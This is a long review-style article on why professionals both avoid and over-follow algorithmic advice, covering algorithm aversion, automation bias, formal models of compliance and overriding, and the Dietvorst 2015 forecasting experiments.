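# Why professionals follow algorithms they distrust: reconciling compliance bias with algorithm aversion

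## What the two findings are and how they are measured

Many professionals now make decisions with an algorithm's output in front of them. A police officer may see a risk score before deciding how closely to protect a victim of domestic violence, and a child welfare worker may see one before deciding whether to open an investigation. Researchers use "algorithm" broadly, for any rule that turns data about a case into a forecast or a recommendation, whether it is a short statistical formula or a machine-learning model. Such rules usually forecast better than people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. Two lines of research seem to give opposite answers about whether people make good use of algorithms.

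Take a university admissions officer who uses a statistical model to forecast how applicants will do. The model ranks one applicant near the top, the student does badly, and the officer goes back to trusting their own reading of the files, although the model is still the better forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues gave this reaction the name algorithm aversion, after experiments in which people who had watched a model forecast, errors included, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not. (The single bad forecast is a simplification. Their participants watched ten or fifteen.)

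In domestic violence cases, Spanish police use VioGén, a system overseen by the Interior Ministry, to rate the risk that the woman will suffer further abuse. Officers are taught that they may overrule the rating when the evidence contradicts it, but according to officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), they accept it about 95% of the time. The auditing organisation Eticas (2024) gives the same figure and takes it from a 2014 study, which may also be the source of the officials' figure.

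The admissions officer gives up a tool that outperforms them, while the police officer rarely departs from one. A general attitude of trust or distrust toward algorithms cannot explain both patterns.

### Aversion, appreciation and two kinds of over-reliance

Algorithm aversion means choosing human judgment over an algorithm that is at least as accurate, especially after seeing the algorithm err, but definitions vary. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) compiles definitions from two dozen papers. Some use the term only when a person can see that the algorithm is superior and declines it anyway, while others apply it to any general disapproval. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a "softer" form, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which is more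 accurate. It adds that avoiding an algorithm does not look like a mistake where people outperform it. This matters for interpreting workplace data, because a professional who overrides a poor tool may simply be doing the job well.

Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. The term comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). In one of its experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, were given 163 pounds as advice, and guessed again. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people.

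Logg and colleagues do not present their results as a refutation of Dietvorst and colleagues. Their participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake, and in the earlier experiments, too, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to human judgment or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues do dispute the habit of citing the 2015 paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. The habit is well established. When they asked 119 researchers to predict how people would respond to advice about romantic attraction, the researchers on average expected aversion, but the participants had shown appreciation.

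Automation bias is an older idea, and much of its early evidence comes from aviation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error that it produces. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system failed to flag it.

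Skitka's group measured omission errors by having 80 undergraduates fly simulated trips, watching gauges and a map while steering with a joystick. Half had an automated aid that announced events as they occurred. The aid did not announce six of the events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups could see the gauges equally well, so the most likely reason for the difference is that students with the aid had stopped looking at them.

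Unlike these terms, compliance bias has no settled technical definition. A workable one is following a recommendation more often than one's own reading of the case warrants, whether from trust, inattention or self-protection. The self-protective motive distinguishes it from automation bias. Suppose a police officer interviews a woman and concludes that she is in serious danger, but the system rates her risk as low. The officer lets the rating stand because changing it would mean writing a justification and answering for it later. If the low rating proves wrong, an observer will count a commission error, and the file will look the same as that of a colleague who never thought about the case. If the rating proves right, the observer will count no error, even though the officer still complied against their own judgment.

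The remedies also differ. Better training in reading the evidence might help the inattentive colleague, but it would do little for an officer who has read the evidence correctly and is afraid to act on it.

### Four measures of reliance

The simplest measure is a choice between a human and an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants whether their own estimates or the model's should determine their bonus, and in most of the studies participants had to commit to that choice for ten forecasts they had not yet seen. Filiz and colleagues had participants choose between an algorithm with a 70% chance of success and a human expert with a 60% chance. Success paid €4, so choosing the expert lowered the expected payment from €2.80 to €2.40.

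Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgment the alternative is. Logg and colleagues reused one of the Dietvorst tasks without showing participants how the model had performed, and 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's. Only 66% preferred it to their own, so some apparent distrust of algorithms is probably confidence in one's own judgment.

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves after seeing a recommendation. The person makes a first estimate, receives the advice, and makes a final estimate:

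weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 48 has moved 8 of a possible 20, for a score of 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4. A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. Scores can fall outside that range. For example, a person who retreats from 40 to 35 scores −0.25. Logg and colleagues follow common practice and count negative scores as 0 and scores above 1 as 1. When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and gives no score.

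The weight people give advice should be compared with the weight it deserves. For advice from one randomly chosen person, a good rule is to average the two guesses, which gives a weight of 0.5, but people typically give only 0.30 to 0.35. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, the human advice came from a single person and the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people. By their reckoning, the algorithm deserved a weight of 1. Participants gave it 0.34, against 0.24 for the single person. They favoured the algorithm but fell much further short of the weight it deserved (by 0.66, against 0.26 for the person), so the result can accurately be called either appreciation or underuse.

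The formula needs a first estimate, and workplaces seldom record one. Studies of deployed systems therefore tend to report an acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that become the final decision. The override rate is the remaining share, where the final decision departs from the recommendation. These rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because they don't show how often a person would have decided differently without the system. An officer who accepts 95 of 100 ratings might have decided only five cases differently and overridden the system in all five. Or the officer might have decided 30 differently and given way in 25. The acceptance rate is 95% either way, but the officer gave way in none of the disagreements in the first scenario and in five out of six in the second. Even those 25 are not necessarily all compliance bias, since a recommendation sometimes changes a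 person's mind for good reasons.

The remaining measure is the error rate when the advice is wrong, which requires knowing the right answer, as Skitka's group did. Besides the six silences, the aid gave six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the experimenters had told the students that those instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not. The students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives on average, or 65%, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly more often than those without it, 88.67 times against 83.68. People can therefore have a high error rate on wrong advice and still perform better overall with an aid, which this measure doesn't capture.

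### Choosing an algorithm and complying with one

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes algorithm aversion and automation bias as opposing phenomena, complying too little and complying too much. However, the experiments on aversion mostly measure an earlier decision, whether a person will hand a task to an algorithm before seeing any particular output. Compliance is what the person then does with the output in each case. If both findings lay on a single scale, the admissions officer and the police officer would be hard to reconcile.

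The same person can behave both ways without contradiction. An admissions officer might argue against buying a model that ranks applicants, then confirm nearly every ranking once the university has installed it, because arguing against the purchase took only one meeting and overriding the model would take new work on every file.

Trust and compliance can differ in other ways too. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that a child welfare worker may trust a tool's estimate of risk and still depart from it, because the decision also depends on resources, recent investigations and the content of the call. Skitka's students did nearly the reverse, underrating their aid but still following its mistakes. The aid's directives were correct 94% of the time, and the students estimated about 82%. This result is suggestive but limited, because the students gave their estimates after the session. Steering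 also took most of their attention throughout, so some of the errors may reflect haste.

Some experiments have measured both which source of advice people prefer and how much they use the advice. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that preferring one source of advice did not predict whether or how people used it. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants bought stock forecasts and then decided how far to follow them. They paid most for the algorithm's advice but relied on it no more than on a financial expert's.

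So the two findings need not conflict. But the distinction does not explain the high acceptance rates, and it is not entirely clear-cut. De-Arteaga and colleagues define aversion as ignoring a tool's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong, which people do when the output is already on the screen. If this aversion carried over fully into police work, officers who had seen VioGén fail would override it often. Something presumably keeps acceptance high, and there are four main possible explanations.

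### Four reconciliations and two rivals

- The default position is the outcome that takes effect if the professional does nothing further. If it explains the difference, acceptance should be high where the recommendation stands unless someone changes it, and should drop where the professional has to enter a decision from scratch.
- Error visibility is whether the professional gets to see that a particular recommendation was wrong. On this account people stay loyal to algorithms whose mistakes they never learn about, and acceptance should fall once the mistakes come to light.
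- Institutional endorsement is the backing of an employer, a law or a professional body, through rules, targets, audits or protection from blame. It predicts that acceptance will follow the penalties for departing from a recommendation, even when private opinion of the algorithm stays the same.
- Requested advice is advice that the professional chose to consult, and imposed advice appears in the workflow regardless. If this is what matters, people who distrust an algorithm will avoid consulting it when they can, and will often follow it when they cannot avoid seeing it.

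The prediction about imposed advice is the least certain of the four, because people who didn't ask for advice may resent it and have less reason to use it. The four conditions can also occur together. A police station could have a pre-filled rating, little feedback on outcomes, a supervisor who queries changes and no way to switch the system off. Researchers could not tell from the station's acceptance rate alone which of these mattered. They would need evidence in which one condition changes while the others stay the same.

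One explanation that would make the reconciliations unnecessary is that the studies measure different things. Research on forecasting had produced a similar contradiction. Feedback on accuracy turned people away from algorithms when they forecast from a set of cues, but had the opposite effect when they extended a series of past values. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the cue studies had asked people to choose a forecast, while the time-series studies had measured how far they took advice. When they ran a time-series task with a choice measure, the discrepancy disappeared. Different measures could also explain part of the gap between aversion in the laboratory and acceptance at work, since one literature counts choices and the other counts final decisions.

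The other rival explanation, that the studies observed different people, has little support in the evidence on professionals. Dietvorst and colleagues studied online workers and university laboratory participants whose average age was in the low twenties, while police officers have training, experience and an employer. But when Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting tasks to 301 online participants and 70 American national security professionals, the professionals discounted advice from every source more heavily, which made them less accurate. If experts treat advice this way when nobody is supervising them, a 95% acceptance rate among police is harder to explain by who they are. Inattention does not seem to be limited to beginners either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experimental work, reports complacency in both novices and experts and finds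 that simple practice does not cure it.

The studies differ in their tasks as well as in the people studied, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may matter more. Most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where the correct answer can be known at the time, while most studies of aversion involve predicting what someone will do, where any forecaster will sometimes be wrong. VioGén does not fit this explanation well, because its ratings predict future violence and officers accept almost all of them.

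## Models of why a professional follows or overrides a recommendation

Economists and management researchers have built formal models of how a professional with a particular motive would respond to a recommendation. Looking for that behaviour in practice is one way to find out why professionals follow recommendations. None of the three main models assumes that people like or dislike algorithms as such. High acceptance and frequent overriding can both result from what professionals stand to lose by a decision and what they find out afterwards.

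### A penalty for being wrong against the advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person choosing between a safe action and a risky one. For a judge deciding on bail, detaining the defendant is the safe action and releasing them is the risky one. Release is the better choice if the defendant would return to court and commit no new crime. The judge cannot know this in advance, so they decide using p, the probability that the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime if released.

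The judge can make two mistakes. Detaining someone who would have behaved costs cI, and releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear costs cII. Correct decisions cost nothing. Release therefore has an expected cost of p × cII, and detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cI. The judge should release as long as

p × cII ≤ (1 − p) × cI, which rearranges to p ≤ cI ÷ (cI + cII).

If a bad release is four times as harmful as a needless detention (cI = 1 and cII = 4), the judge should release anyone whose risk is 20% or lower.

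When an algorithm recommends one of the two actions, McLaughlin and Spiess add a cost that the judge bears only if the decision goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. DII is the extra cost of ignoring a "detain" recommendation and releasing someone who then offends. DI is the extra cost of ignoring a "release" recommendation and detaining someone who would not have offended. These penalties fall on the judge alone, because a new crime does the same harm to the public whatever the algorithm recommended. In the inequality above, the judge replaces cII with cII + DII after a "detain" recommendation, and cI with cI + DI after a "release" recommendation. With DII = 5 and DI = 1, the thresholds are as follows.

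| Recommendation | The judge releases if the believed risk is at most | Bail example |
|---|---|---|
| None | cI ÷ (cI + cII) | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20 |
| "Detain" | cI ÷ (cI + cII + DII) | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.10 |
| "Release" | (cI + DI) ÷ (cI + cII + DI) | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 |

Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 15% after weighing all the information, including the recommendation. Without a penalty, the expected loss is 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 from release and 0.85 from detention, so the judge releases. If the algorithm has recommended detention and the penalty applies, the expected loss from release rises to 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, so the judge detains. The judge's view of the defendant has not changed, so this is self-protective compliance bias.

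A judge can follow a recommendation in this model without trusting the algorithm. The recommendation can change what the judge believes about the defendant, and it can also change how sure the judge needs to be before releasing them. A judge who thinks the algorithm is worthless will not change their belief, but will still detain the defendant at 15%, because the penalty depends on what the algorithm recommended, whether or not the recommendation was credible.

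The same judge has a good reason to dislike the algorithm. If its recommendations give the judge no new information, their only effect is to add a possible penalty, and the judge would be better off never seeing them. The wish to avoid that penalty could therefore lead someone like the admissions officer both to oppose buying a model and to comply with it afterwards.

The penalty changes the judge's decision only within a certain range of believed risk. After a "detain" recommendation, the judge in the example follows the algorithm despite disagreeing when the believed risk is between 10% and 20%, and still overrides it when the risk is below 10%. Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants, and the judge's estimates of their risk range evenly from 0 to 100%. The judge would override 20 of the recommendations without the penalty and 10 with it. The acceptance rate would rise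 only from 80% to 90%, even though the judge would follow the algorithm in half of the cases where they disagree. After a "release" recommendation, the penalty leads the judge to release defendants whose believed risk is between 20% and 33%, even though the judge would rather detain them.

The harm this does depends on the size of the penalty. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the algorithm each have one clue, equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the defendant offends whenever the two clues add up to at least 1. With the bail losses above, where a needless detention counts as 1, a judge working alone would lose 0.40 per case on average. An algorithm that recommends detention whenever its clue exceeds one half would cut the loss to 0.20 if there were no penalties. With the penalties in the table, the loss would be 0.22, so the tool would still do much more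 good than harm. But if the penalties were so heavy that the judge never overrode the algorithm, the loss would be 0.63, and the court would do better without it.

The reason is that a cut-off of one half works well only as advice, which the judge can combine with their own clue. An algorithm deciding alone, with the same penalties for errors, should detain whenever its clue exceeds 0.2. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, found a related problem in sequences of decisions, where recommendations that would be best if always followed can perform very badly when people follow them only some of the time.

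### Where the penalty comes from

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons for the extra penalty. The first is institutional. A bad outcome can trigger an audit, a lawsuit or public anger, and a decision that went against a recommendation is harder to defend. If a new employee performs badly, the manager can explain the hire more easily if the pre-employment test was favourable than if it advised against hiring. People who evaluate judges are supposed to assess reasoning, not results, but they often know how a case turned out, and this may affect their view of the judge's reasons for departing from a recommendation.

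The other ground is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. People judge losses and gains against a reference point, which McLaughlin and Spiess assume is the recommended action. If the judge overrides the recommendation and does worse than following it would have, the difference counts as a loss, and the judge multiplies it by a factor λ greater than 1. This produces exactly the penalties in the model, with DI = (λ − 1) × cI and DII = (λ − 1) × cII. A λ of 2.25 would give the DII of 5 in the bail example.

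The institutional penalty and loss aversion call for different remedies. A court could reduce the penalty by promising not to hold reasonable overrides against its judges, and Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky offers evidence on how much such protection matters. Loss aversion would remain, because a judge would feel the loss even if nobody else reviewed the decision.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a simpler penalty for every override, right or wrong, such as having to fill in a form to justify the change. If this penalty is d, the threshold after a "detain" recommendation becomes (cI − d) ÷ (cI + cII). With d = 0.5, the threshold is 0.10, the same as with the penalty for wrong overrides, so the two judges would have identical acceptance rates.

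They would behave differently in other cases, though. When certain that the recommendation is mistaken, a judge who fears only wrong overrides will always override it, but a judge who finds the form more trouble than a needless detention (d greater than 1 here) will let it stand. Paperwork should also matter less as the stakes rise. If both errors become twice as bad and the form stays the same length, the threshold moves back up from 0.10 to 0.15. Of the four proposed reconciliations, this version is closest to the default position, since the professional saves effort by leaving the recommendation in place.

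The difference matters for a system such as VioGén, where the safe action is to protect a woman more closely. If an officer raises a low rating and no abuse follows, nobody can tell whether the extra protection worked or was unnecessary. The officer is unlikely to be seen to have made a mistake, so fear of a wrong override is a weak reason to leave a low rating alone. McLaughlin and Spiess expect the same asymmetry in courts and hospitals. A judge who needlessly detains someone may face no scrutiny, because nobody observes how the defendant would have behaved if released. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test might annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued. If officers often accept low ratings that they privately think are wrong, the reason is more likely to be the effort of changing them or a shortage of staff to provide protection than fear of blame.

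### Leaving some recommendations out

If recommendations distort decisions, a designer can sometimes improve those decisions by making fewer recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm answer "don't know" when it is unsure. In the two-clue example without penalties, the best plan is to recommend release when the algorithm's clue is below one third and detention when it is above two thirds, and to answer "don't know" in between. Three possible answers convey more information than two, so this would help any judge. A judge who fears penalties benefits further because neither release nor detention goes against a "don't know". If the penalty applies to wrong releases, both cut-offs should move up so that the algorithm recommends detention less often.

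Many tools display a risk score and no explicit recommendation, but a doctor may still read a high score as advice to order a test. For these tools, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest hiding scores in the middle of the range. This removes information, so for a professional who faces no penalty it would only do harm. It helps when the distortion caused by a middling score outweighs the value of the information in it.

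McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) later tested selective advice in an online experiment, reported in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. They randomly varied which recommendation algorithm each participant had while making 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants did best with an algorithm that assumed people follow advice only when they are uncertain. They outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone. This is good evidence for designing advice around the people who will receive it, but much weaker evidence for the penalty, because the experiment used an assumption about when people comply and did not test why they do.

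### Overriding to look skilled

A penalty for wrong overrides cannot explain why some professionals override too often. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, starts instead from the concern that a worker who always agrees with the algorithm will look replaceable.

In this model a worker forecasts which of two things will happen, such as whether a firm's cash flow will rise or fall. The worker is either skilled, and forecasts better than the algorithm, or unskilled, and forecasts worse. The worker knows which, but the manager initially considers both equally likely. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and then the outcome, and revises their opinion of the worker's skill. The worker wants that opinion to be as high as possible.

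The firm would get the most accurate forecasts if unskilled workers copied the algorithm and skilled workers relied on their own judgment. Weitzner proves that this arrangement cannot last. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, an override would prove skill even if the forecast turned out wrong, so unskilled workers would start overriding too. In the model's equilibrium, unskilled workers override in some of their disagreements with the algorithm, often enough that an override no longer proves skill, even though they believe the algorithm's forecast is probably right in those cases.

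Weitzner gives an example in which the unskilled worker is right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and the skilled worker 62%. The unskilled worker follows the algorithm in only about 1.5% of disagreements. Workers' forecasts are right 58.5% of the time on average, compared with 60% if the firm had used the algorithm alone. This case is rather extreme, because the algorithm is barely better than the unskilled worker and ignoring it reduces accuracy only slightly.

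A much better algorithm reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. If the unskilled worker, the algorithm and the skilled worker are right 55%, 80% and 90% of the time, solving Weitzner's equations shows that the unskilled worker still overrides in about 46% of disagreements. Workers' forecasts are then right 79.3% of the time, compared with 80% for the algorithm alone and 85% if all workers used it efficiently. The table gives the manager's resulting belief that the worker is skilled, which started at 50%.

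| | Forecast was right | Forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker followed the algorithm | 53% | 12% |
| Worker overrode the algorithm | 78% | 33% |

In Weitzner's model, a wrong forecast does less damage to a worker who overrode the algorithm than to one who followed it. McLaughlin and Spiess assume the reverse, that people suffer more for a mistake they made against the advice. The models differ on how supervisors and the public react to the same event. Researchers can measure such reactions, and have done so in experiments on blame for overriding. Weitzner cites one finding consistent with his model, from Shaffer and colleagues (2013), that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who relied on computerised recommendations.

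### When each motive should be stronger

Weitzner's argument applies only under certain working conditions. The manager has to see the algorithm's forecast, or an override would not stand out. Everyone has to learn the outcome whichever forecast the worker gave. The decisions also have to be important and fairly infrequent, since a manager who sees hundreds of forecasts can judge the worker by track record. And the worker's pay or job has to depend on the manager's opinion. A worker guaranteed a wage regardless of performance would have no reason to override for show, but Weitzner thinks such guarantees are rare, partly because they would attract unskilled workers. A corporate treasurer fits these conditions well, unlike a police officer who rates many similar cases in a secure public job.

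The penalty model fits workplaces where rules or habit create an expectation that people will follow the recommendation, and where someone investigates overrides that end badly. It also fits jobs in which nobody gets credit for a successful override. For example, when a judge releases someone against advice and nothing goes wrong, the decision may go unnoticed.

Concern for reputation can lead a professional to follow a recommendation as well as to override one. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models an expert who recommends either a safe or a risky option, with no algorithm involved. Other people learn about the expert only if someone tries the risky option, so the safe option leaves the expert's reputation unchanged. The better that reputation is, the stronger the evidence the expert needs before recommending the risky option. A judge with a good reputation and this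 motive would detain in doubtful cases, following the algorithm when it recommended detention and overriding it when it recommended release. Their acceptance rate would therefore depend mostly on how often the algorithm recommended detention.

Some professionals override a recommendation because they have information the algorithm doesn't use, rather than out of concern for blame or reputation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe warehouse workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba who sometimes pack orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm recommends. The workers can see that some items fold, which the algorithm does not take into account.

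### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the models so far, the professional already knows how good the algorithm is. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, ask whether a professional can find this out on the job. In their main example, a doctor sees a series of patients and decides whether to biopsy each one, with a machine's recommendation each time. The doctor does not know whether the machine's judgment is better or worse than their own. Only a biopsy reveals whether a patient is ill, so if the doctor sends a patient home without one, nobody checks the machine's recommendation and the doctor learns nothing from the case. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

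A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a good machine flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, while a bad machine flags 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The doctor's own accuracy falls between the two. The good machine is 1.5 times as likely as the bad one to flag an ill patient (90 ÷ 60), so each correct flag the doctor sees multiplies the odds that the machine is good by 1.5. The good machine is half as likely to flag a healthy patient (10 ÷ 20), so each false alarm halves those odds. While the doctor trusts the machine, they biopsy only the patients it flags.

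Suppose the machine is good and the illness is rare, with 10 ill patients in every 100. The machine flags 9 of the ill patients and 9 of the 90 healthy ones. The doctor biopsies the 18 flagged patients and finds that the machine was wrong about half of them. Each correct flag multiplies the doctor's odds that the machine is good by 1.5, and each false alarm multiplies them by 0.5, so together the 18 results multiply the odds by 1.5⁹ × 0.5⁹, or about 0.075. A doctor who was 90% sure that the machine was good would now be only 40% sure. The best evidence in the machine's favour is the 81 healthy patients it correctly did not flag, but the doctor never finds out that they were healthy.

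At some point in this decline, the doctor starts to override the machine and biopsies patients who seem suspicious, whether or not the machine flagged them. These biopsies also test some of the machine's all-clears, so the doctor starts to see how good it is. The doctor's trust recovers, they go back to following the machine, and the visible false alarms accumulate again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the illness is rare enough, this cycle never ends, so the doctor keeps switching between following and overriding the better machine. With the numbers here, that happens when about 16% of patients or fewer have the illness.

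Now suppose the machine is bad and the illness is common, with 50 ill patients in every 100. (The decision would have to be about a more drastic procedure than a biopsy, because the doctor would order a biopsy for almost everyone.) The machine flags 30 of the ill patients and 10 of the healthy ones. The doctor sees three correct flags for every false alarm, and the doctor's estimate of the odds that the machine is good rises by a factor of almost 190. The machine also missed 20 ill patients, but the doctor sent them home and does not count them against it. When more than about 36% of patients are ill, there is some chance that the doctor will trust the bad machine permanently. Hidden outcomes can therefore keep a doctor following a bad tool too often, as well as overriding a good one.

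The doctor in this model does not start with a prejudice against machines. In its press release about the research, ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, stressed that systematic overriding need not come from algorithm aversion. One extension of the model adds a prejudice by having the doctor give the machine's visible errors more weight than they deserve, much as people seemed to do in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. If this bias is strong enough, the doctor can permanently dismiss the better machine.

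The result depends on the questionable assumption that the doctor learns nothing from patients they send home. Those patients provide some information even without a biopsy. For example, if the machine keeps flagging people who look healthy to the doctor, it is probably not the good one. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a doctor who took full account of such evidence would eventually reach the right conclusion. Busy doctors may well not do this, but we cannot tell from the model how many do.

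Bail decisions hide outcomes in a way that favours compliance. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether they would have committed a crime if released, so a judge who follows every "detain" recommendation never sees one proved wrong. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives a more general result about people who choose repeatedly between a sure option and a gamble with an unlikely bad outcome. A rational person takes the gamble only while the likely benefit, including what they might learn, justifies the risk. Either they keep taking it forever and learn the true risk, or they stop and go on overestimating it. A judge who released a few defendants against advice, had an early bad experience and stopped doing so would go on overestimating the risk, and would keep following the algorithm partly because they were no longer collecting evidence against it.

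### Where the predictions differ

The three models differ most clearly about what would happen if an employer changed one condition and left the rest alone.

| Change in the workplace | Penalty for wrong overrides | Overriding to look skilled | Verification bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors can no longer see the recommendation | Acceptance falls | Acceptance rises | No change |
| Pay and job no longer depend on how decisions turn out | Acceptance falls | Acceptance rises | No change |
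| Professionals learn the outcome of every case | No direct change | No change, since they already do | Acceptance rises for good tools and falls for bad ones |

The entries for the penalty assume that institutions impose it. If the penalty comes from loss aversion instead, hiding the recommendation from supervisors should make little difference.

Another test of these models is the quality of overrides. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, professionals override only when confident, and a heavier penalty raises the confidence they require, so overrides should become rarer and more often right. If professionals instead override to look skilled, many overrides come from the weakest workers, and stronger career pressure should make overrides more common and less accurate.

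If mistakes made by choosing the safe option stay hidden, fear of blame should make professionals much more reluctant to override cautious recommendations than risky ones. An acceptance rate that pools both kinds of recommendation would hide this difference. Weitzner's model has no safe option, and its workers override equally often in both directions.

Verification bias also predicts that professionals who see outcomes only when they act will follow the tool less after a run of visible false alarms and return to it later, even if the tool, the rules and the penalties stay the same.

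## Experiments on choosing an algorithm after seeing its errors

The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model loses faith in a good machine because the doctor learns of its false alarms but not of its correct all-clears. Researchers can test whether real people lose faith after seeing an algorithm's mistakes by running experiments in which they control what each participant sees. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five such experiments for their 2015 paper.

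### The 2015 experiments

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a master's programme in business. They forecast how well real past students had performed, as a class percentile, from facts such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. They could also consult a statistical model that forecast from the same facts, using the records of hundreds of earlier students.

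The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the student's actual result after each one. Another group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the actual results. A third group saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the actual result side by side. The control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count in ten rounds, which paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result.

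Two online experiments used a different task, ranking American states by number of departing airline passengers. Participants completed ten practice rounds and then made one paid forecast, worth $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Another laboratory experiment returned to the task about business students but replaced the participant's own forecasts with those of an earlier participant, so nobody was choosing between the model and themselves.

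In all four of these experiments, the model was more accurate, but seeing it forecast made people less likely to choose it. Most people who had not seen it forecast were willing to use it. The last column of the table gives the approximate difference in the share choosing the model between people who had seen both forecasters and people who had not seen the model. These differences are estimated from the paper's statistical tests.

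| Task | Alternative to the model | Participants | Average error, model and human | Fall in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Own forecasts | 361 | 22 and 27 percentiles | About 40 points |
| Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 410 | 4.5 and 8.9 ranks | About 13 points |
| Airline passengers, repeated | Own forecasts | 1,036 | 4.3 and 8.3 ranks | About 15 points |
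| Business students | Another person's forecasts | 354 | 22 and 27 percentiles | About 23 points |

Of the people who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better over the practice rounds. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it forecast, although in the smaller airline experiment this difference could have been due to chance.

The fall was much smaller in the airline task, where the model made about half as much error as the participants. This suggests people give an algorithm some credit for a large advantage. But the tasks also differed in other ways, including where the participants came from and how many paid forecasts they were committing to.

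People who practised without the model also learned that the task was hard, yet they remained willing to use it. The fall in willingness therefore depends on seeing the algorithm make errors, not simply on learning that the outcomes are hard to predict.

### What people concluded from the errors

At the end of the first experiment, participants estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. The actual rates follow from the bonuses, since each forecast that close earned $1 and there were ten rounds.

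| What the participant had seen | Estimated hit rate, model | Estimated hit rate, self |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 47% | 37% |
| Own forecasts only | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts only | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate | 18% | 14% |

People began by greatly overestimating both the model's accuracy and their own, and seeing either one's forecasts brought their estimate of it closer to the truth. Some of the lost confidence in the model was therefore reasonable. But people who saw only the model's forecasts corrected their estimate of the model while still overestimating themselves, so they wrongly concluded that they were the better forecaster.

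This cannot be the whole explanation, because people who saw both still estimated that the model hit more often, and most of them bet on themselves anyway. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in the model and in the human forecaster on a five-point scale. Those who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the two, and most people who rated them equally chose the human. People seem to have chosen the model only when they were clearly more confident in it, and seeing its errors removed that difference.

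In the remaining experiment, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied how accurate a forecast had to be to earn money. People were less likely to choose the model when a forecast had to land within 20 percentiles instead of five. The easier target had made them more confident in themselves without reducing their confidence in the model.

The 2015 results count against the popular theory that people reject algorithms because they hope for a perfect forecast and believe only a human could produce one. Participants in every group thought the model was more likely than a person to be exactly right. In the larger airline experiment, even participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right chose it less often if they had seen it forecast (55%) than if they had not (63%).

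Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later, related work by Dietvorst and Bharti, who found that the first unit of error bothers people more than later ones. The difference between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 therefore feels larger than the difference between forecasts off by 10 and 12. People would pay more for a model with a better chance of being perfect, even when its average performance and expected earnings were the same as another's. Someone with these preferences might choose an erratic human over a steady algorithm, but only if they thought the human had the better chance of being perfect, and the participants in 2015 thought the opposite.

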